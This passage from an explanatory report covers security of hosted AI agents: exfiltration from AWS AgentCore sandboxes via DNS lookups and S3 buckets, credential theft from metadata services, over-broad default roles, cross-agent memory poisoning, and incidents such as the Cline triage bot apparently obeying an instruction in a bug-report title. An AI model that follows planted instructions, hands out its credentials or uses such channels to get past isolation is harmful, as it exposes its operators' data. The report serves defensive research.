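Snowflake is also working on stronger isolation. Snowflake (2026) announced in September that PromptArmor would test some of its unreleased features, beginning with a sandbox for the command-line agent. The sandbox uses a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is closer to what Willison recommends. Developers can already choose a cloud mode, described in Snowflake's *CoCo CLI cloud sandbox*, that runs commands in a container hosted by Snowflake, where they can't read files or credentials on the developer's computer. However, the agent still acts in Snowflake as the developer, and the local version's read-only option doesn't work in cloud mode.

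## Do cloud sandboxes contain the code that agents run?

A sandbox can isolate code from the developer's computer, the internet, or the company's cloud account, and a product can provide one kind of isolation without the others. Code that runs on a cloud machine instead of the developer's computer, as in Snowflake's cloud mode, may still have an internet connection or a login that works in the company's cloud account.

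Host isolation confines the code to its own virtual machine or container, separate from the physical computer and other customers' programs. Network isolation stops the code from sending data out or receiving instructions. Credential isolation stops the code from obtaining keys that an attacker could use elsewhere.

AWS's AgentCore code interpreter shows how much these can differ within one product. The programs that agents write for it usually run without review, so if one is malicious, the customer depends on the sandbox to contain it.

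### The virtual machine

AWS runs each interpreter session in its own small virtual machine using Firecracker, its open-source software that also underlies Lambda and Fargate. Code that gains full control of one of these machines still has to break through Firecracker to reach the host. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust (2026), who got past the interpreter's network restrictions, praised this isolation as stronger than what other vendors of hosted agents provide.

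AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker flaw, reported by Anthropic, that might have let a program with full control of a virtual machine run code on the host. An attack would also have required other conditions, such as a custom operating-system kernel, and the flaw was in an optional component that is off by default. AWS says the flaw affected none of its services.

Host isolation mainly protects AWS and its other customers. An attacker who wants a company's customer records doesn't need to reach the host, because the records are in the company's own account and the interpreter may have permission to read them.

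### From a CSV file to customer records

Customers who configure their own interpreter choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network the customer controls within AWS. Sandbox mode was the simple way to keep code offline, and AWS originally promised it provided "complete isolation with no external access".

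To test this, BeyondTrust's researchers ran a command in Sandbox mode that tried to contact a server they controlled. The connection failed, but the DNS lookup that preceded it still reached them. Because a lookup can carry stolen text out, as in the SalesBleed attack on Agentforce, and the response can carry text back, the researchers had a two-way channel.

Researchers built a full attack around hidden instructions in a CSV file, a spreadsheet saved as plain text. When a chatbot receives the file for analysis, its agent may include the contents in the model's input. If the model follows the instructions, it writes a program that uses DNS lookups to fetch commands from the attacker's name server, runs them in the interpreter and returns the output through more lookups.

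The researchers used this channel to list the account's files in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. They then read a customer list with phone numbers and partial Social Security numbers, a set of secret keys, and a revenue table. The data was fictional and the account was their own. The three files totalled 601 bytes, so about 15 lookups of 45 bytes each could carry them.

The interpreter's role had permission to read all of them. A role limited to one S3 bucket (a container for files) would have exposed only that bucket's contents.

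BeyondTrust does not report how often the model followed the file's instructions. But hostile code can also get into the interpreter even if no one misleads the model. The interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party software packages, and a compromised one could open the same channel as soon as a program loaded it.

### A fix, a rollback and another fix

BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS then asked for a demonstration of two-way communication, which the researchers supplied in October. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, but told the researchers on 17 November that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a better one.

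On 23 December, AWS said it would change the documentation rather than fix the behaviour. A week later, it gave the finding a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the channel on 15 April.

AWS has closed the lookup channel out of Sandbox mode. BeyondTrust added this to its article but left the older recommendations and answers to common questions in place, so anyone who reads only those parts will conclude that AWS never fixed the problem.

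Before the fix, AWS argued that the service was "operating as expected". It publicly described Sandbox mode as a middle option that substantially restricts network access and needs little configuration. Programs in this mode need name lookups to reach S3, and customers who want complete isolation can use VPC mode.

BeyondTrust confirms that S3 access was a key customer requirement, and AWS was right that a program can't contact S3 without looking up its address. But S3 only requires lookups of AWS's own names, not of every domain on the internet, and the April fix made this distinction. AWS had also promised complete isolation until the researchers' report led it to change the wording, so customers who believed the promise had not misread it.

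Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap (Hadad, 2026, *Cracks in the Bedrock*). Its researchers noticed that the virtual machine held an address for uploading logs to S3. A machine that could reach S3 could probably look up domain names, so they tried an unrelated outside domain, and the lookup succeeded. They then sent a short piece of text to their own name server. Unit 42 reported this to AWS on 17 November, the same day AWS told BeyondTrust about the rollback.

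### What Sandbox mode still lets through

Two later tests confirm the April fix. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, the cloud consultant Gebala found on 26 April that lookups of AWS's own names succeeded in Sandbox mode while lookups of outside names failed. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports the same result.

Gebala thought AWS had tightened the mode before Unit 42's article appeared on 7 April, which conflicts with BeyondTrust's date of 15 April. Tests on 26 April can't settle the question, but BeyondTrust was in direct contact with AWS, so its date is probably right.

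Sonrai, a cloud security company, also found that code in Sandbox mode can read from and write to any S3 bucket that accepts the request, including an outsider's. The interpreter doesn't need a role for this, because the attacker can make the bucket public or supply a web address that grants temporary access. Sonrai's researcher used such a bucket to send commands into the sandbox and collect the output, and worked with BeyondTrust to add this second channel to its demonstration.

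Bucket access is the more serious gap for bulk theft because a program can upload a megabyte in one request instead of thousands of lookups. Sonrai Security classes this access as intended behaviour, not a vulnerability. It says AWS can't easily change it because AWS doesn't know which buckets each customer needs, and new restrictions could break legitimate programs.

Gebala suspected a similar route through S3 but did not test it, and expected a narrow role to block it. Sonrai's result shows that a narrow role limits what the code can read but doesn't stop it from writing to an attacker's bucket with access the attacker supplies.

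AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as offering "limited external network access" and names S3. This description is accurate but omits that the access extends to other people's buckets. One of the automatic settings checks AWS offers customers, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks an interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode.

### Does VPC mode leak as well?

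When BeyondTrust's findings became public, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advised companies to immediately move interpreters that handle critical data to VPC mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. AWS recommended the same mode for complete isolation, but Gebala found that switching to it was not enough.

Gebala's test network had no route to the internet, and a direct connection to an outside server failed as expected. But the interpreter could still look up outside domain names. By default, lookups from such a network go to an AWS resolver, which has its own internet connection.

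Gebala then added AWS's DNS Firewall, which filters lookups, and set it to allow only names belonging to AWS. With nothing else changed, the outside lookup failed. One consultant ran the test in one account, and it did not include an actual theft. But it used the same mechanism that BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had used to move data, so data could very likely have left this way.

The headline claim that VPC mode "leaks" needs some qualification, because AWS had told Unit 42 that VPC customers could use the DNS Firewall against this kind of theft. It had not presented the mode as safe from theft through DNS lookups without the firewall. But customers have to add the firewall themselves, and AWS's main setup guide, *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, doesn't make the need obvious. It says the mode has no internet access by default, and its troubleshooting advice is to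 make sure that name lookups are enabled.

The different settings currently compare as follows.

| Network setting | Lookups of outside names | Direct connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Succeed | The whole internet |
| Sandbox, before 15 April 2026 | Succeed | S3 |
| Sandbox, now | Fail | S3, including outsiders' buckets |
| VPC without DNS Firewall | Succeed | Whatever the customer's network allows |
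| VPC with a DNS Firewall allowlist | Fail unless the name is on the list | Whatever the customer's network allows |

VPC mode is also the only mode that lets a customer limit which S3 buckets the code can reach. Sonrai Security recommends setting this limit on the private connection to S3. If a company adds the DNS Firewall but allows connections to every bucket, the code can still send data out through S3, which can carry more data than DNS.

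Other vendors' network filters have failed too. Smalley (October 2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, another service for running code in isolation. An agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to send data to networks outside its allowlist.

### Keys inside the virtual machine

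The interpreter needs credentials to use S3 under its role, and it gets them from the metadata service inside its virtual machine. In 2025, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that any program running in that machine could also read them. The interpreter rejected code that contained certain strings, such as the service's address, but the researcher easily got around this filter by assembling the strings from pieces.

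A program in the Sandbox network mode could reach S3 but not most other AWS services, so a role's permissions for the blocked services were useless there. The researcher copied the credentials out and used them from another computer to call one of those services, which shows that the sandbox doesn't limit what an attacker can do with credentials taken out of it.

The researcher could run code on the interpreter directly and read the output. An outsider who has only misled the agent needs a way to get the credentials out. DNS lookups worked until April 2026, and sending the credentials to the outsider's own S3 bucket still works.

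AWS responded that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the role suitable permissions. It also published a page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that in every network mode "any code or actor running inside the VM" can read the credentials. The page recommends least privilege and says a role should have no more privileges than the people who can use the interpreter.

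This defence is stronger than the one AWS gave for lookups, because the interpreter's programs can't use the role without credentials and the warning is explicit. But a customer who has chosen a mode called Sandbox may not look for a separate page about credentials.

AWS did make the metadata service harder to misuse in one way, by requiring a session token, a temporary code that a program must first obtain through a different kind of request. Unit 42 had found that the service answered simple requests without one. The token matters most for AgentCore Runtime, the part of AgentCore that runs the agent. Some web applications have a flaw that lets an outsider make the server fetch an address the outsider chooses. Without the token requirement, an outsider could steal the credentials of an agent with this flaw using a single web request.

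Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents require the token. When Unit 42 published its findings, the code interpreter accepted requests with or without the token by default, except in accounts that had not used these features before that date, where only requests with a token work. Requiring the token does little to stop hostile code already inside the interpreter, because the code can request a token first. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* demonstrates this and points out a more reliable solution, which is to create the interpreter without a role so that the virtual machine has no credentials to steal. This suits an interpreter that only does calculations on an uploaded file.

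Any new way to run code in these machines is therefore also a new way to reach credentials. In September 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) covered another BeyondTrust finding, in which the name of a software package was enough to reach an agent's AWS credentials. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that two flaws in AgentCore's software development kit could let attackers run commands in the sandbox and reach the credentials from there.

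An attacker may not need to run code. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), researchers at Zenity told a publicly accessible agent to open the metadata service's address with its ordinary web tool, and the agent returned its own credentials. Its default role then gave them access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. Separate virtual machines did not protect the other agents, because the researchers reached them through AWS's normal controls.

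Such thefts are hard to trace. AWS's audit log attributes anything done with stolen credentials to the interpreter's role. By default the log doesn't record when someone runs code on an interpreter. BeyondTrust found that even with extra logging turned on, the log records who made the call but not the code, which customers have to capture separately.

### One shared environment for many agents

Google's Dialogflow CX is a platform for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants. Companies use it in finance, healthcare and general support, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot's conversation flow, for example to look up an order or check a number.

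Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in the environment where Google ran Code Blocks. All agents that used Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project shared one environment, which Google managed and customers could not inspect. Any Code Block could change the environment's system files, including the one that ran all those agents' Code Blocks.

An attacker needed permission to edit one agent's conversation flow, and could then add a Code Block that replaced the shared file with an altered copy. The altered copy then ran whenever a customer wrote to any of these agents. It could read the full conversation and send it to an outside server. It could also make the chatbot display text the attacker chose, such as a request to log in again, and capture the password the customer typed.

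AgentCore separates sessions with virtual machines, so hostile code in one interpreter session doesn't alter the next. Dialogflow isolated only whole projects, so an employee with permission to edit just one unimportant chatbot could take over the chatbot that handled payments if both used Code Blocks in the same project.

The other two kinds of isolation were also weak. Google lets companies set up a perimeter around their cloud services to stop data from leaving, but the Code Block environment was outside it and had open internet access. Its metadata service also gave out access tokens for an account that Google managed. The account had few privileges, so the tokens did little harm, but Varonis warned that they would have become dangerous if Google had ever given the account more access.

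This attack required permission to edit a chatbot, which The Hacker News (2026) calls "the whole entry point". The article contrasts the attack with ForcedLeak and SearchLeak because it did not involve misleading a model. An outsider who could only submit a form or a support ticket could not have carried it out. The realistic attacker was a dishonest employee or someone who had stolen a chatbot editor's login.

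Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the flaw in June, and Varonis knows of no attacks before then. However, an attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards, and Google's logs did not record the change to the shared file. Companies that used Code Blocks before the fix can check who edited their conversation flows, but they can't inspect the environment where an altered file would have run.

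## How much can an agent reach by default?

The default role of one AgentCore agent let Zenity's researchers reach the others. People trying out an agent rarely start by writing a permissions policy. The cloud provider's setup tool supplies one, and a company may still be using it when the experiment becomes a product.

An administrator can't determine everything the agent can reach from that policy alone. If the agent is allowed to call a program that has more access, it can use that program's access too.

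### Permissions as a graph

Draw each role as a point, with an arrow from *x* to *y* if a program with role *x* can make a program with role *y* do something. Let *P*(*x*) be the data that role *x* can read or change directly. The reach of *x* is then

*R*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) ∪ *P*(*y*₁) ∪ *P*(*y*₂) ∪ …,

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are all the roles that can be reached from *x* by following arrows, in any number of steps.

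Suppose a company runs two agents on AgentCore. A help agent answers customers' questions from published articles. A finance agent reads invoices and uses a code interpreter, whose own role can read the payment files. The company wants the finance agent to have access to its interpreter, but wants no other access among the three. The help agent should reach only the articles and its own memory, where AgentCore stores its past conversations, so an outsider who took it over would gain little.

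In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 showed that an AWS tool could give agents far broader access. The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program that deploys an agent and, by default, creates a role that sets its permissions. Unit 42 found that this role used wildcards, asterisks that stand for every resource of a given type. An agent with the role could read any agent's memory, invoke any agent, run code in any interpreter, and download any container image (the packaged copy of a program and its files that the cloud service uses to start it). The researchers named the result "Agent God Mode".

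If the help agent has this role, its reach changes as follows.

| Data | With a role limited to its own resources | With the toolkit's role |
|---|---|---|
| Help articles and the help agent's memory | Yes | Yes |
| The finance agent's memory | No | Yes, directly |
| The finance agent's container image | No | Yes, directly |
| Invoices | No | By invoking the finance agent |
| Payment files | No | By running code in the finance interpreter |

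The toolkit's role doesn't mention invoices or payment files, so an administrator who checks only the help agent's policy won't notice the last two rows. Denying the help agent direct access to the payment files wouldn't protect them, because the interpreter opens the files and AWS checks the interpreter's role.

Of the two indirect routes, the interpreter is more dependable for an attacker because it runs whatever code it receives, whereas the finance agent's model may refuse the prompt it receives. The formula therefore gives the most that an attacker could reach. Torkura (2026) points out in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that an interpreter adds no access if its role permits no more than the agent's own.

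Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated cloud attacks. According to Torkura, Unit 42 had demonstrated the attacks on images and memory, and Mitigant then ran all four in an AWS account. Excluding set-up, they took less than a minute.

Both teams assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent. This is a big assumption, because a misled model can call only the tools its developer gave it. If the help agent can only search articles, a support ticket can't make it download a container image, even if its role permits that. To use all of the role's permissions, an attacker has to run code where the agent runs or obtain its credentials, as Zenity did.

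The wildcards also make a weakly protected agent everybody's problem. Suppose the company has 20 agents, and each has a 2% chance of being taken over in a given year. If only the finance agent can reach the payment files, the risk to those files is 2%. If all 20 agents have the toolkit's role, any of them will do, and the chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Agents built on the same model and software would tend to fail together, which would lower the 33%. But an agent that talks to the public probably runs a higher risk than one used by three accountants, and the security of the payment files would now depend on both. Putting the finance agent in a separate AWS account would remove these arrows, since the grants Unit 42 found apply within one account.

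### Why a secret identifier didn't help

A program has to give the identifier of an agent's memory to open it. The toolkit's role permitted access to every memory in the account, so an attacker still needed only the identifier.

Guessing the identifier would be hopeless. The one in Unit 42's example ends in ten apparently random letters. If each can be any upper-case or lower-case letter, there are 52¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, possible endings, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take more than four million years.

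But the finance agent needs to know its own memory's identifier, and Unit 42 found that it was in a file in the target agent's container image. The toolkit's role let any agent download that image. An attacker who controlled the help agent could therefore download the finance agent's image, read the identifier and open the memory. The image would also give the attacker the finance agent's source code.

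The attacker needed the identifier as well as the memory permission, but the same role supplied both the permission and the means of finding the identifier. Requiring the identifier therefore added one download to the attack.

Torkura recommends keeping identifiers out of images and supplying them when the agent starts. This would remove one copy of the identifier, but it could still appear elsewhere, such as in a log, and the help agent would still have permission to open the finance agent's memory. If the help agent's role covers only its own memory, an attacker who learns the identifier can't use that role to open the finance agent's memory.

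The role also allowed agents to write to each other's memories. In Mitigant's test, the attacking agent planted an instruction in the victim's memory. AgentCore regularly condenses recent conversations into long-term records, and it turned the instruction into one of these records, which kept affecting the victim's later sessions. In the terms used above for database leaks, the finance agent's memory was now part of *W*, the set of places where the attacker can write. An outsider could therefore mislead a company's finance agent through the help agent, even if the company kept every email, ticket and web page away from the finance agent.

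An administrator might not find out afterwards what an agent did, because AWS's audit log omits memory access, calls between agents, and code run on an interpreter by default. Customers can turn on logging for these events, but Torkura found that AWS then hides what an agent wrote to memory.

### One identity for all the agents in a Google project

On Google Cloud, the comparable problem came from a shared identity. Vertex AI Agent Engine, now called Agent Runtime, hosts agents that customers build. By default, all agents in a customer's project act through one service agent, an identity that Google manages.

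In *Double Agents*, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 built an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them. When the researchers deployed and called the agent, it gave them the service agent's credentials, which let them list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project, whether or not the agent needed the files.

The researchers wrote and deployed the malicious agent themselves, so the study shows how much damage a compromised agent could do but not how an outsider would compromise one. Unit 42 suggests that a company might deploy a stranger's ready-made agent that was malware disguised as a productivity tool. This is possible, but the researchers didn't test it.

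In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber had described an insider attack in January. They looked for the least access an attacker would need and found that permission to update an existing agent was nearly enough. They hid code in a currency conversion tool, and when somebody used the tool, the code ran and obtained the same service agent's credentials. With those credentials, an employee who had no right to open the storage buckets could read them, along with other users' chat sessions and the agents' memories. This is a confused deputy attack, but the deputy was Google's hosting service, and the attack didn't require a model to misread anything.

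The credentials in Unit 42's study also worked outside the customer's project. The researchers downloaded container images from Google's private repositories, and they found deployment files in a Google-managed project that hosted the agent. Those files named another restricted bucket, which the credentials could not access. The credentials exposed some of Google's code, but Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering Google's production images, which would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' agents this way.

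### Broad scopes without matching permissions

A Google access token carries OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used with. The scopes on the agent's token included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google's Workspace office software, and customers could not edit the list. This finding was less serious than it sounds.

A scope, like Snowflake's ceiling on agent sessions, only limits the use of permissions that the identity already has. By default, the service agent had no Workspace permissions, so the stolen token could not read anyone's email. Unit 42 calls this an effective boundary but still objects to the scopes, because they would not limit the token if an administrator later gave the service agent access to Workspace data.

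Shparaga and Hasson found the opposite combination in a different part of Vertex AI, which runs large computing jobs with a program called Ray. A user with read-only access could open a command line with full control of the main machine and take its service agent's token. The service agent's role included permission to obtain tokens for other accounts, which might have let the researchers go much further, but the token's scopes didn't cover that operation. They could still read and write storage buckets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, because both the scopes and the permissions were broad for those services.

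### How a shared identity grows

Google's documentation makes no secret of the principle involved. Deployed agents can access everything their service account can, according to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*. (A service account is an identity for a program, and service agents are one kind.)

The effect gets stronger as a company adds agents. When an agent needs more access than the default, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* explains how to grant the service agent another role. Every other agent that uses the same service agent receives that access too. If the company's agents need the sets of permissions *N*₁, *N*₂, …, *N*ₖ, the shared identity must have

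*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₖ,

and so each agent has all of it. Every grant may be reasonable when an administrator makes it, yet the help agent gains access to the sales database on the day somebody deploys a sales agent. The shared database accounts that Wang and colleagues described cause the same trouble among human users.

### What AWS and Google replied

AWS told Unit 42 that the roles the toolkit generates don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS added a warning to the documentation that these roles are for development and testing.

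The advice is sound, but the toolkit creates the role for any developer who doesn't supply another, and those developers are the least likely to have read about permissions. AWS could fairly argue that a tool for quick experiments has to work before anyone knows what the agent will need. That argument is weaker for the agent's memory and image repository, because the toolkit sets them up itself and could have named them in the role instead of using wildcards.

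Google first told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", although it passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42's study, Google revised its documentation to explain which identities the service uses and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* lists the same two measures. Neither measure changes anything for customers who keep the default service agent.

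A customer's own account can have much narrower permissions than the service agent. But if the customer attaches one account to all its agents, that account will also accumulate the permissions each of them needs. To avoid this, the customer needs a separate account for each agent, or at least for each group of agents that do similar work.

### Have the defaults changed?

AWS now directs new projects to the AgentCore CLI instead of its older starter toolkit. AWS's *A starter toolkit for using Bedrock AgentCore* says the toolkit remains available for existing work. In June 2026, AWS's *Runtime Permissions* still described how the toolkit creates a role when the developer doesn't specify one.

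In June, AWS warned that the policies the new CLI created also granted broad access and were "not suitable for production environments". By December, AWS had rewritten the page to advise using broad deployment permissions only for development and testing. The page's sample role for running an agent is a clear improvement on what Unit 42 found, because it omits the wildcards for memory, interpreters and other agents. However, the sample still lets an agent download every container image in its account and region, and the page doesn't show the role that the CLI generates.

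The sample role also lets an agent request a token in a user's name in two ways. One requires proof from the company's login system, while the other accepts any user identifier the program supplies. On the same page, AWS advises customers to deny the unverified method in production if their application can provide the proof, but it doesn't connect this advice to the sample role. Hostile code running as the agent could presumably use the unverified method to name a user other than the one the agent was serving, so a company that copies the sample should remove the permission for that method.

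Google has made a larger change, but customers have to opt in. They can now give each agent its own identity, which Google recommends. By default, an agent with its own identity can call models, write logs, and use only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. An administrator has to grant any other access, such as to a storage bucket.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that tokens for these identities work only in the environment where the agent runs. Anyone who tries to use a copied token on another computer gets an error. This would block Unit 42's method, in which the agent handed over credentials for use elsewhere. It would not stop hostile code from using the token inside the agent's own environment, where the narrower permissions have to limit what the code can reach. Customers can switch the restriction off, though Google strongly discourages it.

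In August 2026, an agent deployed without this option still ran under the shared service agent, according to Google Cloud. Its *Agent Platform access control with IAM* still noted that month that the permissions of the platform's service agents can include reading all Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in a project. Google has built a much safer arrangement but left the old one as the default. It may be reluctant to change the default because existing agents could stop working if they lost access to files they rely on, though that reason is weaker for new agents.

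### How many deployed agents have too much access?

The two vendors' defaults show what a careless deployment looks like, but not how many companies have one. The available figures all suggest that excess access is common, but none is a good measurement, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in that finding.

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to describing actual settings. Tenable, which sells cloud security software, reports that 18% of organisations have at least one role that AWS's AI services can assume and that has seriously excessive permissions. The figure doesn't show how many agents use these roles, and it doesn't cover Google Cloud.

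The security company Cequence and the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates found a much higher figure. They report that two-thirds of agents have standing permissions broader than least privilege, which companies review periodically, rarely or never (Alger, 2026, *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*). Yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. Either many of them are wrong or they disagree about what "necessary" means, and both are reasons to distrust surveys that ask companies to judge their own agents.

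Other surveys mainly record such judgements. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that agents often borrow a person's identity or a shared one and inherit its permissions. The alliance is a non-profit, but the security company Aembit commissioned the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reported in the same week that most respondents to a survey thought agents often receive more access than their tasks need. The ITPro and Help Net Security articles may well describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. A later report from the alliance, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by Zenity, found that agents often exceed their intended permissions. This is a different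 problem from having too much access, since an agent can hold excess permissions for years without using them.

A better study would compare what each agent's role permits with what the agent does over several months. If a role allows 200 kinds of action and the agent uses 12, an administrator has good reason to ask whether it needs the other 188, although a few may be for rare events such as restoring a backup. The comparison would also have to include the other agents and interpreters the agent can reach, or it would miss the invoices and payment files in the earlier example. AWS and Google are in the best position to do this across many customers. A company can do it for its own agents, but on AgentCore it first has to turn on the logging that AWS leaves off by default.

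## What has happened outside security research?

Researchers carried out the attacks on Snowflake's coding agent, Agentforce and AgentCore, and none of those attacks has known victims. Outside research, AI products have played some part in thefts of customer records and deletions of databases. Usually the product held keys that thieves stole, served as the attacker's tool, or made a destructive mistake with no attacker involved. Of four well-documented attacks from 2025 and 2026, probably only one used planted text to steer a company's own agent.

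### Four attacks on companies and developers

Three of the four attacks tampered with software that developers download. Two of those went through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages.

| Attack | Entry point | Permission used | Known loss | Part played by the AI product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer extension, July 2025 | A GitHub token with too much access | Changing the extension's source code | None, because the code failed to run | The malicious code tried to call it |
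| Nx packages, August 2025 | Shell commands in the title of a pull request | Publishing packages on npm | 2,349 distinct passwords, keys and tokens | The malware used it to search computers |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | Reading customers' Salesforce records | Customer records and the credentials in them | It held the tokens |
| Cline package, February 2026 | Probably instructions in the title of a bug report | Running shell commands, then publishing on npm | An unwanted program in about 4,000 downloads | It probably followed the instructions |

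The Salesloft Drift breach was the largest theft of company data among these incidents. Drift is an AI chat agent that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, so it held tokens that gave access to their records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Google and its security firm Mandiant, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that thieves used those tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. They think the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because the thieves searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and Snowflake tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

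The thieves queried Salesforce themselves with Drift's stolen tokens, so they didn't need to mislead the chat agent. Their queries would have worked equally well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same tokens. Still, a company that connects an outside vendor's agent to its customer records depends on that vendor to keep the tokens safe, however well the model resists prompt injection.

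In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner explains on behalf of Nx, a set of tools for building software, that an attacker put shell commands in the title of a pull request. An automated script that checked titles passed this one to the shell, which ran the commands. The attack resembles prompt injection, but no model read the title, and a programmer could have prevented the attack by treating the title strictly as text, as a parameterised query does with its input. The commands gave the attacker enough access to steal the project's npm token and publish malicious versions, which stayed online for four hours.

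The Nx attack used AI tools only after a developer had installed a malicious version. That version searched the computer for credentials, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security firm GitGuardian found up to 1,346 of these repositories. Malware already running on the developers' computers started the agents and gave them the attacker's instructions, whereas in PromptArmor's demonstration on Snowflake, the agent started the malware.

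At one victim, the malware used an installed AI developer tool to look for credentials and obtained a GitHub token, according to Wiz, a cloud security company. The victim's AWS account was configured to trust its GitHub automation, and the attackers abused that trust. Google Cloud reports that they gained full administrator permissions in AWS in less than 72 hours. SC Media adds that they read stored files, terminated production servers and databases, and made the victim's private code repositories public. The AI tool helped with one early step, but the automation's permissions determined how much damage the attackers could do.

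The attacker who compromised Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as an extension in a code editor, also wanted to use the victims' agents. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker obtained a GitHub token with unnecessarily broad access and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. AWS's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the entry for the flaw by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, the code was designed to call Amazon's command-line agent on the customer's computer. A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

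The attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", BeyondMachines reports. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have had no reason to do this. AWS first publicly acknowledged the incident in its bulletin of 23 July.

### The agent that probably obeyed a bug report

Cline makes a coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers added a Claude-based bot that read and sorted every new bug report on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the bot could run shell commands, so it met both conditions for running hostile code through an agent.

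According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot could read the source code and write in bug reports, but it could not change the code or publish anything. However, the bot's job shared a store of temporary files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. Hostile code in the bot's job could plant files there, and the release process, which had the publishing tokens, would pick them up. In the earlier graph of permissions, the shared store was an arrow from the bot to the release process that did not appear in the bot's own list of permissions.

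The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, Khan (writing as adnanthekhan, 2026) describes three further attempts to reach the company, none of which led to a fix. When Khan published the flaw on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

But Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though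 these did not necessarily all go to separate developers' machines, since automated builds also download packages.

Khan called the bot the attacker's most obvious way in but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) presents the best evidence, a deleted bug report that Bargury recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had filed the report on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article, and its title contained an instruction for the bot to install software from the attacker's copy of the project. Khan had separately noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February, which fits the theft Bargury describes. Neither account includes the bot's log of that run, so the case for injection is strong but circumstantial.

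Bargury thinks the intruder copied the idea from a test repository that Khan had left public, and was probably a bug hunter rather than a criminal. The same account had probed a repository where the software company New Relic invited such tests, and OpenClaw, the program it installed through Cline, was harmless. But neither Cline nor the people who received OpenClaw had agreed to a test, so this was an attack with victims even if the intruder meant it as a demonstration.

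Cline stresses that the actual effect on users was low, and its report of no malicious code and no stolen user data supports that. Bargury objected to the low severity rating. Anyone with that token could have shipped malware in the same package, and Cline's users were safe mainly because this intruder chose not to.

### Criminals with agents of their own

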